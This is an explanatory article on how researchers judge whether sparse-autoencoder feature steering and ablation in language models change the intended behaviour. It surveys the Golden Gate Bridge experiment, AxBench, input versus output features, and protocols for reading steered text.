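# Judging whether feature ablation and steering work in language models: what evidence shows that an intervention changed the intended behaviour

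## What are feature ablation and steering, and what would it mean for them to work?

Feature ablation and feature steering change what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes as it runs. The prompt and the model's trained weights stay the same. Both techniques come from interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Steering amplifies a direction in those numbers that researchers associate with a concept, such as politeness or a famous bridge, and ablation removes it. Researchers use the two techniques to control models and to test their own understanding. If a direction is related to politeness, for example, amplifying it should make the answers more polite. Both uses require judging whether the edit had the intended effect. Almost any sufficiently large edit changes the text somehow, so a change in the output is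 only weak evidence that it did.

### Directions in the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. These vectors form the residual stream, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe in *Steering LLMs?* as a direct path from the model's input to its output. The numbers in the stream at a given layer are the activations there. The stream is a convenient place to intervene because all later layers can use a change made at one layer.

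Single entries of the vector seldom mean much by themselves. Interpretability researchers usually assume that concepts correspond to directions, which are patterns across many entries, and that a network can use more directions than the vector has entries because the directions overlap slightly. A feature is one of these directions, or at least a candidate for one.

To find candidates, researchers train a second, smaller network on the activations. This sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a very large set. Its first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

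$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector for one token, and $i$ numbers the features from 1 to $F$. The vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ holds the learned weights by which the encoder detects feature $i$, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The result $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's activation, which is zero when the feature is off. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

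$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned constant vector, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Researchers steer with $\mathbf{d}_i$, which is a different vector from $\mathbf{w}_i$, the one the SAE uses to detect the feature.

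Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over the training activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term penalizes every active feature, so that the SAE uses few of them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert$, the length of the direction, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty to almost nothing by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to match.

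In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained this form of SAE on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a mid-sized commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% uncaptured. The loss has no term for concepts or for what the model goes on to write. Templeton and colleagues list this as a limitation, because reconstruction and sparsity are only a proxy for what they wanted and they had no "ground truth" objective to use instead.

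### Adding, clamping and ablating

The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

The vector $\mathbf{v}$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength, which papers also call the factor or coefficient. The vector doesn't have to come from an SAE. A common alternative is to run the model on two sets of examples, such as formal and informal ones, and subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other.

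With an SAE there is another option, which is to clamp a feature, meaning to hold its activation at a chosen value $c$ whatever the text. The obvious way to do that would be to run the activations through the SAE, overwrite $f_i$ with $c$, and pass the reconstruction on to the next layer. But then the model would also lose everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and its output might change for that reason alone. Templeton and colleagues therefore set aside the reconstruction error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and add it back after the edit:

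$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{f_i \to c} + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} + \left(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

The subscript marks the reconstruction with $f_i$ replaced by $c$. The right-hand side follows because everything except feature $i$ cancels. Clamping therefore also adds a multiple of $\mathbf{d}_i$, but the multiple varies from token to token. It is $c$ where the feature is off and $c - f_i$ where it is active. At high settings, clamping is nearly the same as adding a fixed multiple. If $m$ is the largest activation a feature normally reaches and a researcher clamps it to $10m$, the edit adds between $9m$ and $10m$ times $\mathbf{d}_i$ at every token.

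Ablation means removing a feature or direction from the activations, or replacing it with a neutral value. Clamping to $c = 0$ is one of several ways to do this.

The formulas don't specify $c$ or $\alpha$, and the results depend a good deal on both. Templeton and colleagues measured $c$ in multiples of the feature's maximum activation over the SAE's training data, and usually tried values between −10 and 10. Interesting results typically required values outside the range the feature reaches by itself. They suspected this was because a feature is normally active together with several related ones, whereas steering changes it alone. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The useful strength differed from feature to feature, so the experimenter has to search for it, and needs some idea of what counts as success to know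 when to stop.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known steering experiment used a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also activated on pictures of the bridge and on the opening sentence of its Wikipedia article in several languages, and more weakly on similar bridges and other tourist sights. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. According to Anthropic's post accompanying the paper, the model would ordinarily answer a question about its physical form by saying that it has none because it is an AI, but the steered version replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself…".

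Anthropic then put the steered model online for 24 hours in May 2024. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It answered a request for a love story with one about a car longing to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

Templeton and colleagues tried to establish two claims about this feature and three others. The first claim was that when the feature is active, the relevant concept is reliably present in the text. They called this specificity, though "activation specificity" is a safer name because the claim concerns only the feature's inputs. The second claim was that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour downstream.

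They tested the two claims differently. For activation specificity, they wrote a scoring scale from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text), had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score roughly a thousand activations of each feature, and plotted the scores against activation strength. For influence on behaviour, they showed examples, typically the model's ordinary answer next to its answer with the feature clamped. Anthropic's follow-up, *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), describes these first experiments as "qualitative". In the steering literature, this means that a researcher reads a handful of outputs and judges whether the change makes sense, with no fixed criterion and no count of how often it happens.

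Starting with a few examples was reasonable because the experiments were meant to check the researchers' interpretations of the features, and Templeton and colleagues wrote that improving steering performance was not their main aim. A few examples can provide substantial evidence for that purpose. The researchers labelled the feature using texts in which it was active, then steered on prompts where it was inactive. The result still fitted the label, which would be an odd coincidence if the direction had nothing to do with the bridge. Reading outputs is also quick, and researchers can do it before they know what to measure. Counting bridge mentions would have missed the model's claim to *be* the bridge. However, a few examples can't show how often steering works or what happened on the prompts that weren't displayed.

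Templeton and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations". Anthropic went further in the accompanying post, writing that the steering results validate the features as causes of behaviour, and that the features are therefore likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world. The causal claim is fair, at least for the features and prompts shown, but the abstract lists faithfulness as unresolved.

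### Four claims inside "it works"

Someone who reports that steering worked may mean any of four things:

1. The target behaviour changed.
2. This direction caused the change, and an equally large push in some other direction would not have.
3. Little else changed.
4. The change holds on new prompts.

The claims are separate, and the Golden Gate Bridge model does very well on some of them and badly on another.

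The first claim concerns efficacy, and testing it requires the researcher to name the target behaviour before looking at the output. Otherwise, many different outputs could count as relevant. A model that says it is a bridge would count, and presumably so would one that recommended visiting the bridge or brought up suspension cables. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) criticised the field for relying mainly on "subjective demonstrations". They recommended that researchers state explicitly which properties the steered text must have before judging whether the steering succeeded. They also insisted on a comparison with the unsteered model, which may show the behaviour anyway. The bridge model passes this test because Claude 3 Sonnet does not ordinarily claim to be a bridge.

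The second claim matters more for some behaviours than for others. A random push of the same size is unlikely to make a model talk about one particular bridge, so in that case the content of the output is itself evidence that the direction mattered. But a model might refuse fewer requests, answer more briefly or make more mistakes simply because the intervention disrupted it. Testing for this requires a comparison direction, a random or unrelated vector applied in the same way. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built one by shuffling the examples with and without the concept before subtracting the averages, which keeps the method the same but removes the concept.

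A direction that steers better than a random one may not be the only direction that works. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, steering changes the model's output scores by roughly $\alpha J\mathbf{v}$, where the matrix $J$ measures how sensitive the scores are to each activation. If some vector $\mathbf{v}_0$ has no effect, so that $J\mathbf{v}_0 = 0$, then $J(\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{v}_0) = J\mathbf{v}$, and infinitely many vectors steer equally well. The argument is weaker across prompts, because $J$ differs from prompt to prompt and a vector with no effect on one may have an effect on another. So they also tested it on two models and five traits by adding random perpendicular vectors to $\mathbf{v}$. The average difference in trait scores was about 0.12 standard deviations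 on one model and 0.13 on the other, and differences under 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible.

However, these tests compare one steered model with another, and two weak interventions would look just as similar. Venkatesh and Kurapath present as their most striking result a case where two sentiment vectors pointing in largely opposite directions had nearly the same effect, but this would also happen if neither vector did much. The algebra is a better reason for caution. An effect on behaviour shows that a direction is sufficient to produce it, but does not show whether the direction is special.

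The bridge model does not satisfy the third claim, which concerns specificity. Anthropic called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the activations, and it did move them along only one direction out of 34 million, but it also changed answers to unrelated questions. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested paying the toll to cross the bridge. Side effects can also be much harder to notice. In Anthropic's follow-up study, steering a feature for gender bias also shifted a model's scores for age bias. Later experiments found side effects too. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including ordinary prompting and fine-tuning, on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. No method that steers through activations got more of the target concept into the text than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects, and efficacy and side effects generally rose together as the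 strength increased.

The fourth claim is that the effect extends beyond the conditions tested. The researcher chooses those conditions, and often also the intervention strength that looked best under them. Few steering results are tested as widely as the bridge model, which the public could prompt with anything for a day. By Anthropic's account, it brought up the bridge in response to most queries. The first claim may also hold on new prompts when the third does not. When Yang and colleagues moved from English prompts to other languages, the target concept often still appeared, but the answers tended to become less fluent and less relevant to the question.

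None of the four claims means that the model itself *represents* the concept by means of this direction, though people often draw that conclusion. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If adding a vector reliably makes a model refuse, the experiment has identified a control handle, meaning that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It has not identified *the* refusal mechanism, because the vector may mix several concepts or cause refusal through a process the model never uses without the intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That count depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, and they acknowledge that such verbs may just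 be habit.

Jørgensen and Hansen are more optimistic. They call steering a causal experiment and argue that success would confirm what may be considered the "ground truth" label of a feature. The disagreement is partly about what a label is meant to describe. Steering tests the label "Golden Gate Bridge" directly if the label describes what happens when somebody turns the feature up. But turning the feature up to ten times its maximum gives rather indirect evidence for a label meant to describe what the feature does in an ordinary conversation, at ordinary strength and alongside hundreds of other features.

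## Do the texts that activate a feature tell you what steering it will do?

A sparse autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers who want to steer towards a concept must first find a feature for it. They usually look at the texts that activate each feature and pick a feature whose texts share the concept. Those texts are good evidence of what the encoder detects but weaker evidence of what the model will write when someone amplifies the feature. Since 2024, several groups have tried to measure how much weaker.

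### How features get their labels

An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to study individually, so researchers use language models to label them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that does this. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. They then showed a second model 40 excerpts per feature, each 32 tokens long with the activating tokens marked, and asked it to describe the pattern. One feature was active in phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the second model described it as words for movement or change, often a return. They reported a cost of $200 per million features. To score each label, they tested whether a model could use it to distinguish activating text from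 other text.

The website Neuronpedia publishes labels of this kind for several open models, and people who want to steer often start there. But each label summarises text that activates the feature, and its score measures whether the label picks out more such text. Neither step tests what happens when the feature is amplified.

### Why triggers and effects can differ

SAE training only loosely links the texts that activate a feature to the effect of steering it. The SAE detects the feature with one vector, $\mathbf{w}_i$, and steering adds another, $\mathbf{d}_i$. The effect of $\mathbf{d}_i$ on the generated text depends on the model's later layers, which SAE training does not use.

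Language models predict the next word, so a direction that is active on one word may mostly affect the word after it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The feature is active wherever such a word is likely to come next. Those places have little else in common, so the inputs that activate it have no simple description. They call this an output feature, meaning that its effect on the output is easy to explain in ordinary language.

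To score such features, they measured how much more probable a label becomes to a reader of the steered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{unsteered text})\right]$$

Here $z$ is the label, $p$ is the probability that a scoring model gives it after reading the text, and the averages run over prompts. They compared features only at equal strength, because strong enough steering makes any feature's effect easy to describe by forcing the same words every time. At the one layer they tested, features with clearer triggers had slightly less describable effects on average. The correlation was weak, and it compares labels written from triggers with labels written from effects, so it doesn't directly test whether one predicts the other. Still, the result doesn't support the assumption that a feature with an obvious trigger will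 have an obvious effect.

### Good detectors can be poor at steering

If the texts that activate a feature predicted what steering it does, the directions that detect a concept best should also steer towards it best. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on the same concepts. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For detection, they generated texts with and without each concept and computed AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, an LLM judge rated the model's answers from 0 to 2 for a combination of the concept's presence, fluency and relevance to the instruction.

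| Method | Where the direction comes from | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | The feature with the matching Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | The feature that best detects the concept in training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | A classifier trained to recognise the concept | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference in means | Average activations with the concept minus those without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
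| ReFT-r1 | Trained both to detect the concept and to make the model write it | 0.938 | 0.543 |

Choosing SAE features by detection produced much better detectors that steered slightly worse. SAEs detect with the encoder and steer with the decoder, but accuracy was also almost no guide to steering among good detectors that use a single vector for both. The probe, the difference in means and ReFT-r1 detected concepts about equally well, with no statistically significant difference between them, yet ReFT-r1's steering score was more than five times the probe's.

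Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to the labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. The low detection score for labelled features fits this explanation, because an accurate label should at least predict when its feature is active. Bad labels can't explain the probe's result, though, because the probe was trained on examples of the concept.

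Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation of the gap. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be a vector with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let $J$ again be the matrix that relates small changes in the activations to changes in the output scores. Adding $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ changes the total probability of the concept's tokens by approximately

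$$\alpha \;\sigma_{\mathbf{p}}(J\mathbf{v})\;\sigma_{\mathbf{p}}(\mathbf{r})\;\mathrm{Corr}_{\mathbf{p}}(\mathbf{r}, J\mathbf{v})$$

where $\sigma_{\mathbf{p}}$ and $\mathrm{Corr}_{\mathbf{p}}$ are the standard deviation and the correlation across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. Shafran and Geva call $\sigma_{\mathbf{p}}(J\mathbf{v})$ capacity: it is large if the later layers are sensitive to movement along $\mathbf{v}$. Responsiveness, $\sigma_{\mathbf{p}}(\mathbf{r})$, is small when the concept's tokens are very unlikely in the context, and also when they are already nearly certain. The correlation is alignment, which is high if $\mathbf{v}$ raises the concept's tokens in particular.

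A direction needs capacity, responsiveness and alignment to steer well. In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make a direction suppress its own concept. Detection doesn't require these properties, so a probe can be just as accurate when it separates texts by a part of the activations that later layers barely use.

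Shafran and Geva tested this by retraining their probes using only the directions that later layers are most sensitive to. Median steering scores rose by between 17% (on Llama 3.1 8B) and 118% (on Gemma 2 9B), while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. So there were directions that work for both detection and steering, but training for detection alone did not favour them.

The formula also implies that a direction's effect changes with the prompt, because $J$ and $\mathbf{p}$ do. For each concept, Shafran and Geva computed the best direction in one prompt and tested it in others. In those other prompts, the direction kept at most 40% of the alignment of the best local direction, and less than 10% in early layers. They worked with probes and differences in means, but the formula is not specific to those methods.

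*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for context by measuring a feature's effect only in texts where the feature is already active. This is a sensible way to learn what the feature ordinarily does, but steering usually turns a feature on where it would have been off, which may have a different effect.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that SAEs did badly on AxBench partly because researchers had picked the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the model's input, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on its output. They score every feature for each role.

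Both scores rely on the logit lens. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist. For a feature's direction it gives

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}(\mathbf{d}_i) = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

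where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $\mathrm{LN}$ is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector. The 20 tokens with the highest logits form a list $L_i$. They are the tokens the direction would promote most if it reached the output unchanged.

For the input score, Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and noted the token in each where the activation peaks. With $T_i$ for these tokens, the score is the fraction that appear in the list:

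$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{\left|\{t \in T_i : t \in L_i\}\right|}{|T_i|}$$

The output score requires an intervention. They ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. Then they looked up $t^*$, whichever token in $L_i$ the model now considered most likely, and computed

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(t^*)}{|V|}\right)p(t^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

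Here $p(t^*)$ is the token's probability and $r(t^*)$ is its rank among all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is close to 1 for any reasonably likely token, and the output score is roughly the steered model's probability for the best token on the list.

The input score is high when the tokens that activate a feature are the same tokens that the logit lens finds in the feature's direction. It doesn't measure how clearly someone could describe what activates the feature. A researcher would feel safest predicting the effect of steering when the input score is high, but the prediction can still fail. One feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B was active on the word "primary", and various spellings of "primary" were at the top of its logit-lens list. Its input score was 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005, and strong steering made the model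 repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 with "hair" at the top of its list had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and it steered the model towards hair.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, and those that did tended to promote words that accompany the top token on the list, such as "lenses" for "contact", so even they were not ideal for steering.

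The early-layer result needs some care because a low output score can mean either that the feature has no intelligible effect or that the logit lens can't detect the effect. Arad and colleagues reply that many early features have coherent token lists. That shows the lens can detect something in early directions, but not necessarily their effects. The "primary" feature, for example, had an intelligible effect but an output score of almost zero.

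Filtering by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues first counted how many tokens from a feature's list appeared in short steered texts. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 with no filter to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with output scores above 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The filter also raised the average within late layers, from about 0.8, so selecting late layers doesn't fully explain the improvement. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. Even very strong steering with those features left each of their 20 listed tokens with less than a 1% chance of coming next.

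This first test is partly circular, because the output score and the count both measure whether the model produces tokens from the same list. The AxBench test is more independent: there, the target concept came from a label based on activations, and a judge decided whether it was present. Arad and colleagues obtained these scores on Gemma 2 9B:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
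| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The score rises by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 between no filter and the strictest one. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare with the original AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their unfiltered run already beat those scores, possibly because they drew different instructions or because the judge scores inconsistently. At layer 20, the score also dips at 0.01, and most of the rise comes at the last step.

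The filtered averages leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, and filtering doesn't make the remaining features steer any better. The averages therefore make SAEs look too good in comparisons with methods that Wu and colleagues scored on every concept, including the comparison in which filtered SAEs score higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31. But this doesn't matter much to someone deciding which candidate features are worth trying. For that purpose, a single steered run on a neutral prompt provided information that the activations had not.

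### When activations do predict the effect

Jørgensen and Hansen reached a more favourable conclusion about activations by using stricter evidence. They replaced automatic labels with tags that people had put on their own posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They used 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For every feature, they computed the fraction of tokens in each post on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever that fraction exceeded a threshold $\tau$. They then scored how well each feature matched each tag:

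$$F_1^c = \max_{\tau}\; \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ is the number of posts where the tag is both predicted and present, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. The weight $w$ depends on $\pi$, the share of posts with the tag, and on a constant $\pi_0$, set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so one false alarm counts as much as ten misses. The score therefore favours features with high activation specificity, which stay off when the topic is absent.

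Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag. They steered Gemma 2 9B with these features at layers 17 and 32 and rated the answers on AxBench's scale. With tags from several of the forums, the features performed about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra weights. Prompting was better overall, but the features nearly matched prompts that used the same tags on the rating for the presence of the concept alone.

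Simple tags like "baseball" may be easier to steer towards, prompt for and judge, and prompting scores also rose with them. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that this would not explain why the features nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating. They also compared their chosen features with random ones, using the original Neuronpedia labels for both, and the chosen features still steered better.

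The output-score filter complicates the claim that activations predict effects, because the filter itself tests effects. The main results show that activation evidence and a steering check together find features that work. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore repeated the experiment without the filter, and performance fell only modestly. They found this surprising, since a correlation between a feature and a topic need not be causal. The filter can remove features with little effect on their own listed tokens, but it doesn't use the tag, so it can't check whether "baseball" correctly describes the features that remain.

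Even the version with no filter depends partly on steering results, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose $\pi_0$ and the minimum of 50 posts by hand, over several rounds, to improve the concept rating of the steered text. They tuned these values only at layer 32 and on seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums are a fair check. The method also worked at layer 17, but not on Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer well with the available SAEs.

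Jørgensen and Hansen's result conflicts with AxBench's less than it appears to, because they selected features differently. AxBench's SAE-A chose features by their single highest activation in each text, so one strongly activating word could be enough. Jørgensen and Hansen required activity across much of a post, penalised false alarms heavily, and kept only the best 50 matches from an SAE with about 131,000 features. A feature that meets these criteria is more likely to represent a topic than a word. Their evidence supports a claim about the best-matching features for broad topics, but doesn't establish how far to trust an ordinary label found by searching a website.

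Other results are just as mixed. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports steering Gemma 3 4B with the SAE feature that correlated best with each of five kinds of meaning, such as social or sensory. All five features moved the output in the expected direction, by 1.7% to 14.7%. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) used AxBench's steering protocol on ten concepts in Gemma 2 9B and reports that SAE features almost never produced text that both expressed the concept and was coherent.

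### Describing effects and predicting steerability

Researchers can describe a feature's effect on outputs directly, rather than rely on a label based on inputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) did this in two ways in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One method used the tokens that the logit lens finds in a feature's direction, and the other used the tokens whose logits changed most when they amplified the feature on random prompts. A language model then wrote a description from each method's tokens.

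A judge then read three sets of steered texts, one from the described feature and two from random features, and had to choose the set that fitted the description. Descriptions based on outputs usually did better on this test, often by a wide margin, while descriptions based on activating texts better predicted which inputs would activate the feature. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best on both tests.

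Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. One feature was active on text about business competition and promoted the concept of war, two topics linked by phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A researcher who had seen only the activating texts might have expected steering to make the model talk about finance.

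Even a correct description of the effect leaves the steering strength unknown. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict it from the SAE's weights before running any intervention. They studied features related to refusal and defined the cost of steering as

$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \geq 0.10\}$$

where $B$ is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses. In other words, $\alpha^*$ is the smallest tested strength that adds ten percentage points to the refusal rate. Their main predictor was how closely a feature's decoder direction resembles its 50 nearest neighbours in the SAE.

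Features in crowded neighbourhoods generally needed less steering strength. The rank correlation was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at −0.546, and weaker on Llama 3.1 8B, at about −0.2. It disappeared at the deepest layer that Khan and colleagues tested in Gemma 2 2B. On Qwen3 8B, the correlation across all features had the opposite sign, and it vanished among the features that reached the threshold. Where the method works, it ranks features by the strength they need but hardly predicts the actual strength. It could save some trial and error on Gemma 2, but it can't replace a test. Khan and colleagues tested only refusal, and they didn't test whether crowded features also cause more side effects.

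Their explanation is that steering one feature also pushes the activations along the similar directions of neighbouring features, which strengthens the effect if those neighbours also promote refusal. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer ones. Steering a feature can therefore have the predicted effect partly because of its neighbours, so success doesn't by itself show that the feature's label is correct.

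Khan and colleagues' selection procedure also gives a rough measure of how much activations can mislead about steering. They started with the 300 features whose activity differed most between safety-related and neutral prompts, then discarded those that barely changed the model's output probabilities when amplified. This left 75 features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and all 300 on Llama 3.1 8B.

### What activation evidence is good for

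Activations are the right evidence when the aim is to detect a concept. For example, a feature can be used to monitor texts for mentions of weapons if it is active on texts that mention them and inactive on others, regardless of how well it steers.

Activations can produce a shortlist of features to steer. One pass over the data records them for every feature, whereas interventions need at least one run per feature. The output score takes about six seconds per feature on a single GPU, so checking 50 candidates takes around five minutes, and there is little reason to skip it. A shortlist based only on the texts that activate each feature will still miss features like the one for reputation, so it helps to search the logit-lens tokens as well.

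A label based on the texts that activate a feature also provides a prediction that steering can contradict, as the label of the Golden Gate Bridge feature did. A label written after reading the steered text can't be tested on that same text. When the prediction fails, the label may still describe the inputs correctly. For example, the feature active on "primary" did detect that word and could be used to find it.

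## What can be learned by reading the generated text?

The most direct way to test a feature's label is to steer with the feature and read what the model writes, but steered text is easy to misread. Readers tend to find the concept they expect, and a language model usually produces different text on every run even without an intervention. Researchers can guard against these problems mostly through decisions they make before looking at any output.

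### How to set up a careful reading

1. Write down the expected change before generating any text. "Mentions gender bias more often" and "makes fewer assumptions about gender" are different target behaviours, and an answer can achieve one without the other.

2. Fix the prompts in advance. Some should give the concept a natural opening, and others should have nothing to do with it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used 38 requests for explanations, on subjects from mathematics to housekeeping, and steered with features unrelated to each request. Without steering, the models' answers averaged about 90 points out of 100, so departures from the question were easy to spot. The wording of a prompt also limits what steering can change. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual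 Treatments*, asked models to react to political advertisements and to remarks at council meetings, and left the tone and the opinion open.

3. Generate text with and without the intervention under the same settings. These include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and any penalty for repetition. McKenzie and colleagues used such a penalty to reduce the loops that strong steering can cause. That suited their question, but it would mislead someone trying to find the strength at which a model collapses. Several unsteered answers to each prompt will show how much the text varies anyway.

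4. Step through several strengths in both directions. Durmus and colleagues (2024), in the *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, show results for strengths from −5 to 5 in Anthropic's tests of social bias. A negative strength pushes the activations away from the feature's direction, so it should reduce the concept on prompts that normally bring it out. If positive and negative steering both make the answers vaguer, the intervention is probably just disrupting the model.

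5. Read each answer to the end, next to its prompt. In most of their tests, Arad and colleagues generated at most 20 tokens per text. That is enough to see whether a word appears, but not whether the model would have answered a question.

6. Hide which text is which. Somebody else, or a short script, can shuffle the steered and unsteered answers and hold back the key until the reader has finished taking notes.

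7. Keep every sample, including the dull and broken ones, together with its prompt and strength.

### From no change to collapse

The "primary" and "hair" features from Arad and colleagues' tests show how the text can change with strength. Each text continues the words "She saw a":

| Strength | "Primary" feature | "Hair" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Low | "woman in the distance, a woman who was dressed in black clothes" | The same sentence |
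| Medium | "teacher who was responsible for teaching her son" | "girl in the crowd, her hair a mess, but her hair was hers" |
| High | "school" over and over, with a few related words such as "education" | "hair" over and over |

The low-strength texts are identical word for word, although the model sampled its tokens at random and the features are in different layers. The most likely explanation is that both runs used the same random seed and neither intervention was strong enough to change any token.

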